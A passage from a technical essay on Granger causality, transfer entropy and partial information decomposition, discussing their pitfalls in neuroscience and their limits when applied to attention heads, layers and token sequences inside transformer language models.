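2. Predict Y from its own past and X's previous error.
3. Add X's previous value to the prediction of Y, and test whether the prediction improves.

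The hidden input enters X as part of the error, so step 2 already accounts for it. A real influence from X also transmits the part of X that was predictable from X's past, and this part improves the prediction in step 3. In Arai's simulations, the new test eliminated the false influences that ordinary Granger causality found. However, the test assumes that the hidden input has no memory and that Y doesn't influence X. X must also have some memory, because otherwise its value equals its error and step 3 adds nothing. Few brain recordings are likely to meet all three conditions.

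Conditioning on every recorded series might seem the safest policy, but it makes real influences look weaker. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, compared Granger causality with a response measure: how much Y moves when X fluctuates by a typical amount, relative to the noise in Y. For two series in a linear system with one lag, they derived

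Granger causality = response × (1 − ρ²)

Here Granger causality is the proportional increase in error variance instead of its logarithm, and ρ is the correlation between X and Y. At a correlation of 0.9, Granger causality is 81% below the response, because Y's own past already provides most of the information that X could add. Cattafesta and colleagues analyzed brain scans of ten people, covering 80 regions. Granger causality was on average 39.4% below the response when they conditioned only on the receiving region, and 73.0% below it when they conditioned on all the others too. They prove that further conditioning never narrows the gap.

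The response measure comes from a linear model fitted to the same recordings, and a hidden cause would distort it too, so it can't replace an experiment. Still, a researcher risks finding a false influence by leaving a series out and missing a real one by including it.

### Timing and stationarity

Both measures depend on sampling the signals fast enough. In the earlier example, X affects Y after one step and transfers 0.5 bits. If the researcher records only every second step, the value of X that matters most is missing, and the transfer entropy falls to 0.08 bits. Recording only every third step reduces it to 0.02 bits. Using too few lags leaves part of Y's history or of a common cause out of the regressions, while using too many makes the estimates noisy.

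*The research progress on effective connectivity in adolescent depression*, a review of brain-imaging studies, warns that the lag in functional MRI, which differs between regions, undermines any inference from time order. The review also raises the assumption of stationarity, which is that the statistical relationships stay the same throughout the recording. If X excites Y in the first half of a recording and inhibits it equally strongly in the second, a single regression over the whole recording gives a coefficient of zero.

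Measurement noise can reverse the apparent direction. If X drives Y but the recording of X is poor, Y's past contains information about X that the recording missed, and this can help predict X. *Granger causality revisited* (Friston, Bastos and colleagues, 2014) found Granger causality accurate when there was no measurement noise and the dynamics were stable.

### Randomness and the amount of data

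The signals must also contain some real randomness. Suppose X alternates between 0 and 1 and Y copies it one step later. Y's own past then predicts Y perfectly, so X's past can't improve the prediction and both measures are 0, even though forcing X to a different value would change Y. Chattopadhyay makes the general point that no test of this kind can find a cause for a series that determines its own future.

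The opposite failure occurs when X is random and continuous and Y copies it exactly. The full regression has no error, so the ratio of variances is infinite. Schreiber notes that transfer entropy diverges in the same way. Deterministic coupling can therefore produce a value of zero or infinity, depending on how predictable the source is. This matters for a transformer because its forward pass is deterministic.

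Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, defend the value of zero in a similar case. They argue that if Y's past fully determines X, then X has no independent influence on Y, so a measure of independent influence should be zero. This is consistent with their definition, but experimenters mean something different by influence.

Transfer entropy needs far more data than Granger causality. With ten series and three past values of each, the full regression for Granger causality has 30 coefficients. If every value is either 0 or 1, the same history has 2³⁰ possible patterns, about a billion, and transfer entropy depends on the probability of each. Researchers can use estimators that make assumptions about how these probabilities vary. Barnett and colleagues noted in 2009 that simple estimators, which sort values into bins, often fail to converge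 on the right answer. They also knew of no general significance test for transfer entropy, whereas Granger causality has a standard one.

With only two series, the estimates can be fairly robust. *Causality indices for bivariate time series data* (Edinburgh, Eglen and Ercole, 2021) compared ten measures on four kinds of simulated system and recommended transfer entropy and a nonlinear form of Granger causality. Both were robust to rounding errors, a little random noise and at least 20% missing data. Comparing series two at a time avoids the problem of dimension, but it doesn't account for common input.

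### Influence that belongs to two series jointly

A transfer entropy can be hard to interpret even when every probability is known exactly. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) shows this with two examples that use exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

In the first example, X is a fresh coin toss at every step. Y starts as a coin toss and then follows Y_t = X_{t−1} ⊕ Y_{t−1}. In the second, X and Y are both fresh coin tosses at every step, and together they determine a third series, Z_t = X_{t−1} ⊕ Y_{t−1}.

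| Quantity | Two series: X and Y determine Y | Three series: X and Y determine Z |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the result | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information from X's past alone | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Information from Y's past alone | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Information from both pasts together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Transfer entropy from X to the result | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The same, conditioned on Y | (Y is the result) | 1 bit |

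With two series, transfer entropy attributes the whole bit to X. But X's past alone gives no information about Y_t, and if the researcher takes X's past as known and then adds Y's, the whole bit seems to come from Y. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to X and Y jointly. It is still correct to infer that X influences Y, since flipping X always flips the next value of Y, but it is wrong to describe the bit as information that was in X and moved to Y.

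The example with three series is more damaging because transfer entropy misses the influence altogether. X and Y together completely determine Z, yet the transfer entropy from each to Z is 0. It rises to 1 bit for each when conditioned on the other. These two values add up to 2 bits, but Z has only 1 bit of entropy, so they can't be separate contributions.

James and colleagues point out that conditioning, often described as removing a variable's influence, removes information that X and Y duplicate but also adds information that only the two together provide. Transfer entropy is therefore a sum of unique and joint information, and separating them requires a different method. A diagram with an arrow for each pair of series can't represent the joint part.

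### A test on simulated circuits

How much this matters depends on how often real circuits use such logic. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019) first examines every two-input logic gate. For AND and OR gates with random inputs, the transfer entropy from each input is 0.31 bits and the output's entropy is 0.81 bits. Transfer entropy therefore detects both inputs, but the two values sum to 0.62 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits of the output's entropy unaccounted for.

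Transfer entropy has an advantage over patching for AND and OR gates. Noising misses the inputs of an OR gate and denoising misses those of an AND gate, because each method fixes the other input in one state, while a recording covers all four combinations. Patching does better for XOR gates. Flipping either input always flips the output, so an intervention detects the influence, but transfer entropy is 0 unless it is conditioned on the other input.

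Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then used simulated evolution to produce small circuits of 16 on-off neurons. Some circuits had to detect which way an object was moving, and others had to locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at two ears. They kept the circuits that performed perfectly, recorded every neuron during the task, and calculated the transfer entropy between each pair. Since they knew the wiring and logic of each circuit, they could work out which neurons really influenced which. They counted any transfer entropy above zero as a detection.

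| Average per circuit | Motion detection (98 circuits) | Sound localisation (71 circuits) |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences detected | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False influences reported | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Share of real influences detected | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Share of unconnected pairs reported as connected | 6.4% | 15.0% |

There were so many unconnected pairs that, even though only a low percentage of them were reported as influences, more than half of all the reported influences were false. Some ran backwards, from effect to cause. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute some of these errors to repeating signals, which create accidental correlations, and the missed influences to logic like XOR. They didn't condition on the other neurons, so common input and indirect routes probably added to the false influences. A higher threshold would remove some false influences but miss more real ones.

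These conditions were favourable because the neurons had no noise, the recordings included every neuron and every possible sensory input, and the correct lag was known to be one step. The result is a serious warning about pairwise transfer entropy, but the conditional version was not tested.

### The dispute in neuroscience

In 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published a critique of Granger causality in neuroscience, partly about how it is estimated, that drew several replies. Neuroscientists often break Granger causality down by frequency, because brain regions oscillate, and many calculated it by fitting the restricted and full regressions separately. Stokes's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data* (2015), had already shown that this method produces large biases or large uncertainties, with false peaks and negative values, although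 the true quantity cannot be negative.

This happens because leaving out a series changes the kind of model that fits the rest. Even if three lags describe the full system exactly, a model of the remaining series may need infinitely many. In *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017) repeated one of the simulations and confirmed the problem. The estimates were strongly biased with three lags, and with 20 they varied widely from one simulated recording to the next.

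They also confirmed that a known method solves the problem. The researcher fits only the full model and derives the restricted one from it mathematically. *Granger causality for state space models* (2015) had proposed this as the default approach, using models that represent the hidden state behind the measurements. Barnett and colleagues ran the same system 10,000 times with this method and found no negative values and much less bias. Stokes and Purdon's *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al.* (2017) accepted the solution but noted that many analysts still fitted the two models separately.

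The two sides continued to disagree about the other part of the critique, which concerned what Granger causality means. The measure doesn't depend on the receiver's own dynamics. In the earlier example, changing Y's dependence on its own past from ½ to 0.9 makes the variance of Y about four times as large, but F is still ln 2. Faes and colleagues confirmed the equivalent result for oscillations, finding an identical profile of influence from the same sender whether the receiver was tuned to 10, 30 or 50 Hz. Stokes and Purdon consider this a serious defect because neuroscientists usually want to explain an effect such as an oscillation, and the measure leaves out much of what produces it.

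Barnett and colleagues reply that Granger causality measures directed information flow, by which they mean a reduction in uncertainty, and was never meant to describe the mechanism. They classify it as directed functional connectivity. Stokes and Purdon answer that researchers interpreting their data will tend to read "information flow" as mechanism anyway. Both claims seem right, since the first is about what the mathematics establishes and the second is about how people use the results.

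Defenders of Granger causality make modest claims for it. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2009 that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure. They recommend Granger causality for exploring data, since it needs no prior hypothesis about the circuit, and for measuring how much one part of a system helps to predict another. Barrett and Barnett add that it can be informative even when a researcher already knows the equations governing a system, because some coefficients in those equations contribute much more to prediction than others.

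## Do these statistics still work inside a transformer?

Granger causality and transfer entropy compare a signal's present with its past, so they need values in time order. A transformer has three such orders. The first is the order of the layers in a forward pass. The second is the order of the tokens in a text, since every component produces a new output at each token. The third is the order of the steps when the model writes, since each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next step.

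Little published work applies either statistic to a language model's activations. Researchers more often use attention to estimate Granger causality in other data, as *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) does. Even so, the transformer's design determines much of what these statistics could find on each clock.

### Layers as time

Let h(l) be the residual stream at every token position after l layers, and let F be everything that the next layer's heads and MLP add to it. Then

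h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Nothing in this equation is random. Now let X be the output of any component in the first l layers, and let Y be either h(l+1) or the output of any component in the next layer. With the full residual stream as the past, the transfer entropy from X to Y is

T_{X→Y} = H(Y | h(l)) − H(Y | h(l), X) = 0 − 0 = 0

Once h(l) is known, X provides no further information about Y, because whatever X contributed is already in h(l). The statistic is therefore correctly zero for every component, so it can't distinguish name movers from heads that do nothing.

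The problem remains when we condition on less of the stream. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that for almost all possible weights, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two prompts that shared a vector. The vector at any token depends only on the text up to that token, so in principle it identifies all of that text and therefore the output of every earlier component. The proof can fail if a model rounds its numbers coarsely, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all its conditions. In practice, an estimator that sorts activations into bins or keeps only a few dimensions may well give a positive value, but that value would reflect the information the estimator discarded.

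The alternative is not to condition at all, on the grounds that a head runs only once per token and so has no past of its own along the layers. Transfer entropy then becomes the mutual information between X and Y, which can also come from the prompt, a common input to both. Suppose a prompt contains a random bit. An early head, X, copies the bit into an unused part of the residual stream, and a later head, Y, outputs it. Y reads the bit from the token embedding in one model and from X's copy in another. The mutual information is the same in both models, although X influences Y only in the second.

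| Quantity | Y reads the embedding | Y reads X's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between X and Y | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Transfer entropy given the full stream | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Effect on Y of flipping X's output | none | Y flips |

A single patch distinguishes the two models, but no statistic computed from recordings alone could, because their activations are identical on every prompt.

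For whole layers, mutual information is even less useful. If a researcher runs 1,024 different prompts equally often, and each produces a different residual stream at every layer, the mutual information between any two layers is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, regardless of what the layers between them compute.

Some methods do infer causes in deterministic systems. *Unified Causality Analysis Based on the Degrees of Freedom* (Telcs, Kurbucz and Jakovác, 2024) proposes one that also works for random systems, but it assumes that neither series is simply a function of the other and that the system's laws stay the same over time. A transformer breaks both assumptions, because each layer's stream is a function of the previous one and each layer has its own weights. Layers also differ in how much they matter to later ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found by intervention that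 layers in the second half of a model have little influence on the computations after them. A researcher can allow for such differences by analysing each layer separately across many prompts, but the forward pass is still deterministic.

*MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* (2024) reports transfer entropy between the layers of a transformer and uses it to choose which attention layers to remove. It defines transfer entropy as the difference in the target layer's entropy with and without the source layer. This is closer to the result of a knockout experiment than to Schreiber's measure, which is computed without intervening on the system.

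### Tokens as time

A fixed text of 1,000 tokens gives every component a series of 1,000 values, which looks much more like a brain recording. A head's output is a vector, so researchers usually reduce it to one number per token, such as the vector's norm.

Much of the influence inside a transformer occurs within a single time step. When a head in layer 3 affects a head in layer 7 at the same token, both values have the same time stamp, but the standard regressions use only earlier values of X. If X is drawn independently at each token and Y_t = X_t + noise, these regressions detect no influence, even though X drives Y. A researcher could add X's current value to the regression, but time order would then no longer indicate direction. The researcher would have to infer direction from the order of the layers, and both heads would still share the current token as a common input.

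Attention carries influence from earlier tokens to later ones, but rarely at a fixed delay. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the S-inhibition heads at the last token collect information from the second "John", four tokens back. The name-mover heads collect "Mary" from twelve tokens back. Rewording the sentence can change both distances. A regression with one coefficient per lag suits a previous-token head, which always attends to the token just before, much better than a head that attends to a name wherever it occurs.

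### Impossible edges as an error check

On a fixed text, a transformer's wiring rules out many influences. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the important links between a model's features, states that a feature can affect only features in later layers, at the same token or a later one. Neither a head in layer 10 nor another head in layer 2 can therefore influence a head in layer 2 at the next token, so a lagged statistic that reports either edge is wrong.

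Such errors are likely in language models because late layers at one token predict the next token, which early layers then encode. The late layers' activity therefore helps predict the early layers' activity one step later. The text is a common input to both, reaching the late layers as context and the early layers as the next token.

Suppose a text has only two kinds of token, and each token repeats the one two places before it 90% of the time. An early head writes the current token. A late head copies the early head's output from the previous position, because the previous token is the best guess at the next one. The only real lagged influence is from the early head to the late head.

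| What the researcher conditions on | Early to late (real) | Late to early (impossible) |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver's last value | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| The receiver's last two values | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| The full residual stream at all earlier tokens | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When the analysis conditions on one past value, it reports an impossible edge about half as strong as the real one. Conditioning on a second value removes the impossible edge and keeps the real one. Conditioning on the full stream removes both edges because, as before, the stream identifies all the earlier text and therefore everything that earlier components did. The statistic works in this example only when the researcher conditions on enough of the past but not too much, and nobody knows how much that is in a real model.

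Researchers could test a statistic by computing it for pairs of attention heads in which the first cannot influence the second, as well as for pairs in which it can. In GPT-2 Small, a head can directly or indirectly influence only heads in later layers. This gives 9,504 permitted pairs and 11,088 forbidden ones: the same 9,504 in reverse, and 1,584 within a layer. If the statistic indicates an influence as often for forbidden pairs as for permitted ones, its results mean little. If it rarely does so for forbidden pairs, the highest values among them suggest a threshold that a permitted pair should exceed.

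Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) ran a check like this in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They computed transfer entropy between simulated game players that had trained in separate runs and never met, so there was no influence to find. The usual significance test still gave a positive result for 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another. All the players had explored less as training went on, so their behaviour drifted. The test compares the real series with randomly shuffled versions, and shuffling destroys the drift. When Papadopoulos and Psannis shuffled only within short blocks of time, the error rates fell to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the intended 5%. In a version with four learners, the rate was still 9.80%.

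Language models have a similar drift at the start of a text. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of the hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B and found that it rises with the number of preceding tokens before levelling off. Components that don't influence one another could therefore change together over the first part of every text. Shuffling within blocks of token positions, or leaving out the early tokens, might reduce the resulting errors.

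Passing the check would not prove that the permitted edges are real, because common input can also produce false edges in the permitted direction, possibly at a different rate. The check is therefore more useful for finding faults in an analysis than for validating it.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, come closest to fitting a Granger-style model to a language model's activations. They used 50 million tokens of text to model features in one layer of Pythia-160M. Features are directions in the activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The model treats each feature as a weighted sum of other features at the same token and features up to 20 tokens earlier, plus noise. One link ran from a feature for "appeals" to a feature for "affirmed" in legal documents, and another ran from adjectives of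 nationality to the nouns that follow them.

Song and colleagues call these links causal relations between concepts. On the legal texts, the coefficient they were looking for was 19.95 times the standard deviation of all the coefficients, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary lagged regression. But every lagged link connects two features in the same layer, so all of them are impossible edges under the wiring rule. They may plausibly describe the text, because courts that hear appeals often affirm the earlier decision, and the model represents both words. The method may be good at finding such regularities, but it doesn't show that one part of the model influences another.

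### Correlations between heads at the same token

Other researchers avoid the problem of zero lag by measuring correlations at the same token and not inferring direction from timing. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) links features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B when their activations across the tokens of a prompt correlate above 0.9, and takes the direction of each link from the order of the layers. It then removes groups of linked features and measures the change in the model's output. This tests whether a group matters to the output, but not whether each link within it is real. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses methods from brain imaging to find networks of neurons, and shows that masking important ones badly damages performance.

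*Transformer Connectomics* is the most thorough attempt to bring brain-network methods to attention heads. Its structural measure uses only the weights. For an earlier head and a later one, it multiplies the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes by the matrices that determine what the later head reads for its queries, its keys, and the information it collects. It then adds the norms (overall sizes) of the three products. A large sum means that the earlier head writes in directions that the later head can read.

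The functional measure is the correlation between the norms of two heads' outputs across the tokens of a varied collection of texts (100,000 tokens for GPT-2 Small). Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, which inflates their correlations. *Transformer Connectomics* therefore removes the part of each head's activity that can be predicted from the stream's norm, much as brain researchers remove a signal common to the whole brain.

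An algorithm then sorts the heads into communities whose members are active together. The study compared these communities with the seven groups in the IOI circuit using normalised mutual information, a score that is 1 when two groupings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Grouping | Match with the IOI groups |
|---|---|
| Trained model, no correction for the stream | 0.41 |
| Trained model, corrected for the stream | 0.37 |
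| Same architecture with random weights | 0.05 |
| Trained model, IOI labels shuffled among the 26 heads | about 0.17 |

The score of 0.37 is about twice what shuffled labels give. Shuffling the labels is a stricter baseline than random weights because it keeps the trained model's communities. The texts weren't chosen to resemble IOI sentences, so the match suggests that heads that do similar jobs are active on similar tokens even in ordinary text.

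However, correlations can be strong even between heads in the same layer, which can't influence one another. In Llama 3.1 8B, groups of four heads share the weights that produce their keys and values. Correlations average 0.36 in magnitude between heads in the same group and 0.18 between heads in the same layer but different groups. This is a clear case of common input, and it remains after correcting for the norm of the residual stream. The norm is only one aspect of what the heads share, since the residual stream has many dimensions (768 at each token in GPT-2 Small).

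Strong connections in the weights don't reliably coincide with strong correlations either. Across all permitted pairs in GPT-2 Small, the structural and functional measures correlate at −0.03, though the correlation reaches 0.20 within the middle and the late layers. *Transformer Connectomics* describes its functional measure as "correlational, not causal" and leaves effective connectivity to future work. It recommends the communities as a source of candidate circuits to test by patching.

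### Generated text as time

When a model generates text, each token it samples enters the first layer at the next step. Late layers can then influence early layers one token later, so some edges that were impossible on a fixed text become possible. Sampling also adds real randomness. Both changes bring the process closer to the systems for which Granger and Schreiber designed their measures. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) develops a theory on this basis, in which the model is a nonlinear version of Granger's regressions and next-token prediction is a form of Granger causality. The theory concerns tokens and doesn't measure influence between components.

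Recordings used to measure information flow should come from text the model itself wrote. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models, those trained further after learning to predict text, recognise and react to their own generations. Results from web pages may therefore not carry over to text the model generates.

The assumptions fit better, but not completely, because randomness enters only when the model samples a token, after every component has finished processing the previous one. The components themselves are deterministic, so if the receiver's past identifies the text so far, it also determines what every component has just done. Transfer entropy from any component to the receiver is then zero, even though late layers do influence early ones through the choice of token. If the researcher conditions on less, a component that only carries a copy of the model's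 prediction can look as influential as the one that produced it.

Transfer entropy also depends on how random the model's choice of words is. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" 99% of the time and "No" 1% of the time, and the first word decides everything that follows. The choice has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the transfer entropy from the first word to the rest of the answer can't exceed that. If the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero, the model always writes "Yes" and the transfer entropy is zero, even though forcing the model to write "No" would reverse the whole answer.

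Neuroscientists have met the same problem with brief events in the brain that look much alike each time. Shao, Logothetis and Besserve (2022), in *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events*, analyse a linear system in which X drives Y:

Y_t = aY_{t−1} + bX_{t−1} + noise

If an experimenter adds the same amount, α, to X at the same moment in every trial, Y rises by αb on average one step later. The transfer entropy doesn't change, because it depends on how much X varies between trials, and adding the same amount to each trial leaves that variation unchanged.

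If b is 1 and the noise in Y has variance 1, the transfer entropy is ½ log₂(1 + variance of X). This is 0.5 bits when X has variance 1 and about 0.007 bits when X has variance 0.01. In both cases, increasing X by 10 moves Y by ten times the standard deviation of its noise. Transfer entropy can therefore be arbitrarily small while the effect on the mean stays large, but only if X's variation shrinks relative to the noise in Y. If both shrink in proportion, transfer entropy stays the same.

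A head that writes almost the same vector on every prompt would be a comparable case in a language model. Later layers might depend heavily on the head, but the transfer entropy from it to them would be close to zero. Patching in the head's output from another prompt would also miss the dependence, because the new value would be nearly the same as the old one. Setting the output to zero would reveal the dependence, though that method has other drawbacks.

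Longer time steps give the researcher more control. In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used whole rounds of answers as time steps. They had twelve language models answer the same 30 questions 50 times. When a model answered a question, it saw only its previous-round answers to the other 29. This design limits all influence to a lag of one round and prevents the model from copying its last answer to the same question.

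Lee and colleagues tracked twelve features that correspond to symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. They artificially raised one feature for the first 25 rounds and stopped for the last 25. They applied a causal discovery method that tests whether one feature still predicts another a round later after accounting for other features. In Qwen3-32B, for which they report the main results, the depression features mostly reinforced one another, as did the mania features, while links between the two sets were sparser and generally weak or negative. Many activations persisted after the intervention ended.

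This is probably the best match between a time-series method and a language model so far. The lag is known, and links within a layer are possible because the features affect one another through the written answers. The interventions are also stronger evidence than observation alone. The links show that answers expressing one symptom lead to later answers expressing others, but they don't identify a circuit, because any number of heads and MLPs could be responsible. Lee and colleagues discuss whether the models are just keeping their answers consistent in meaning, and argue that this explanation is either compatible with theirs or fits the data less well.

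### Transfer entropy between speakers

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model to measure transfer entropy between people in a conversation. Their semantic transfer entropy is the average of

log₂ p(B's next post | all earlier posts) − log₂ p(B's next post | all earlier posts except A's)

The measure compares the probability of B's next post with and without A's recent posts, to show how much A's posts help to predict it. The language model supplies both probabilities, which would otherwise be hard to estimate for text. To get the probability without A's posts, Goodall and colleagues leave the posts in place but block attention to them from the tokens of B's next post, because deleting them would also change the positions and internal states of all later tokens.

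In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, transfer entropy averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. It was higher from persuader to persuadee in 98% of the conversations. In recordings of counselling sessions, transfer entropy from counsellor to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones, which fits the principle that in this kind of counselling, a good counsellor follows the client's lead.

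Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that a causal interpretation needs the same assumptions as Granger causality. Conversations may not meet them, because a topic that both speakers have in mind could make one seem to influence the other, and because conversations change as they go on. The mask is also incomplete. Other posts can still attend to A's, so any earlier reply from B to A carries some of A's information to B's next post.

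These measurements use a language model to study the speakers. The method is observational with respect to the speakers, because nobody changed what A said, but blocking attention is an intervention on the model, much like cutting one set of paths in path patching. Blocking attention can therefore detect dependence inside a deterministic network, where conditioning on the full past would always give zero. Researchers can apply the same kind of mask to a model's own text, including the sentences of its reasoning.

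## What does splitting information into shared, unique and joint parts reveal?

As the XOR series showed, transfer entropy mixes information that X's past provides by itself with information that it provides only in combination with Y's past. Partial information decomposition separates the two. It might also help with patching, which can miss components that duplicate one another or work only together.

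### Four parts and three equations

Two sources, X₁ and X₂, can carry information about a target, Y, in four ways. Redundancy (Red) is information that each source carries by itself. Unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) is available from one source but not the other. Synergy (Syn) is available only from both sources together. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, relate these parts to mutual information by three equations:

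I(Y; X₁) = Red + Un₁

I(Y; X₂) = Red + Un₂

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

A researcher can estimate the left-hand sides from recordings, but that leaves three equations with four unknowns, so one of the parts needs a separate definition. A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets Red to the smaller of I(Y; X₁) and I(Y; X₂). The table shows the resulting values, in bits, for fair coin tosses that are independent except in the first row.

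| Target | I(Y; X₁) | I(Y; X₂) | I(Y; X₁, X₂) | Red | Un₁ | Un₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ are the same toss, and Y copies it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y copies X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = X₁ ⊕ X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = X₁ AND X₂ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y records both tosses | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An OR gate has the same shared, unique and joint information as the AND gate, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one into the other. The interaction effect in patching, the interventional counterpart of synergy, has opposite signs for the two gates, so patching can distinguish them even though the decomposition can't.

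The last row looks wrong. Each toss determines a different half of Y, so most people would say that each source has 1 bit of unique information. MMI finds redundancy because the sources carry the same amount of information, even though that information is about different things. Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that MMI can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources.

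Other definitions avoid this. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses one that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. It defines Un₁ as the smallest value of I(Y; X₁ | X₂) across all joint distributions that preserve Y's relationship with each source separately. When Y records both tosses, this gives 1 bit of unique information to each source and no synergy.

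The amount of synergy in the AND gate also depends on how synergy is defined. Riedl and Rosas work through a definition that counts only what someone could disclose about Y without revealing anything about either source alone. Whether the two inputs match is a fact of this kind, and under this definition the synergy is 0.31 bits instead of 0.5.

*Modes of Information Flow* (2018) noted that no way of computing the decomposition was widely accepted, and that is still true. Riedl and Rosas report that some properties researchers want from a redundancy measure are incompatible, and advise choosing a measure to suit the problem. The decomposition gets harder with more sources. It has 18 parts for three sources and 166 for four, and *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) shows that a leading two-source definition doesn't extend to the general scheme.

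### Transfer entropy is unique information plus synergy

Transfer entropy is the information that both pasts carry about Y's next value, minus the information that Y's own past carries. Substituting the four parts gives

T_{X→Y} = (Red + Un_X + Un_Y + Syn) − (Red + Un_Y) = Un_X + Syn

This holds for any definition of redundancy. If Y copies X's last value, the transfer entropy is all unique information, while in the XOR series it is all synergy. Williams and Beer call the unique part state-independent transfer and the synergistic part state-dependent transfer, and explain the difference in terms of control. When Y copies X, someone can set Y to 1 by setting X to 1, but in the XOR series they must first check Y's current state.

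Williams and Beer reanalysed the sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing that Schreiber had studied. The unique part was consistent with zero in both directions, so the transfer entropy was almost entirely state-dependent (synergistic). Heart rate carried the most information about breathing when chest volume was low. The split between unique and synergistic parts depends on their redundancy measure. In one simulated system, *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) found that the same transfer entropy was entirely synergistic under Williams and Beer's measure and entirely unique under its own.

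Separating redundancy can still be useful in practice. Halder and colleagues use it to find repetitive steps in a model's written reasoning. They label a step as repetitive when the information about the final answer that it shares with earlier steps outweighs its unique and synergistic information. On a benchmark with labelled repetitions, this method was over 10 percentage points more accurate than measuring information gain or the similarity of the steps' embeddings.

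### Synergy between attention heads

Integrated information decomposition extends the method to time. It treats two components as the sources at one step and as the targets at the next. At each step, information can be redundant, unique to the first component, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts across the two steps.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, use two of the 16: redundancy that remains redundancy, and synergy that remains synergy. Their procedure is as follows:

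1. Give the model 60 prompts, ranging from grammar correction to creative writing, and have it generate 100 tokens for each.
2. At every token, record the norm of each attention head's output.
3. For every pair of heads, calculate the two parts from one token to the next, and average them over time and prompts.
4. For each head, average the results over all the pairs it belongs to.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

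They applied this to Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and to DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs called experts. For DeepSeek, they analysed experts instead of heads. In all of these models, the middle layers were the most synergistic, and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. They call the middle layers a "synergistic core", after a similar finding in human brain scans, where synergy is concentrated in regions associated with complex thought and redundancy in sensory and motor regions.

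The pattern is absent from networks with random weights and from the earliest training checkpoints of Pythia-1B. It emerges gradually as training continues. The transformer architecture alone therefore doesn't produce it.

A separate group, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), found a similar but less tidy pattern in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They ran the analysis while models answered ten school-level maths problems. Synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, but somewhat earlier in Qwen3-4B. In Llama 3.1 8B they alternated with redundant heads across the intermediate layers, and in Gemma 3 12B the pattern was broad and noisy. The MLPs of Qwen3-8B, analysed without attention, showed a gradual transition instead of a distinct middle region.

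### What the ranking measures

The ranking summarizes functional connectivity, so it doesn't show which heads influence which, and common input can make two heads look redundant. The two parts it uses stay the same if the heads in a pair swap places, and averaging over pairs removes any record of a head's partners. Some of the other 14 parts do have a direction, such as information unique to one head that becomes unique to the other, but the ranking doesn't use them.

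Reducing a head's output to its norm also discards most of the information in that output. A name mover head that copies "Mary" and one that copies "John" with equal strength would have the same norm. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification.

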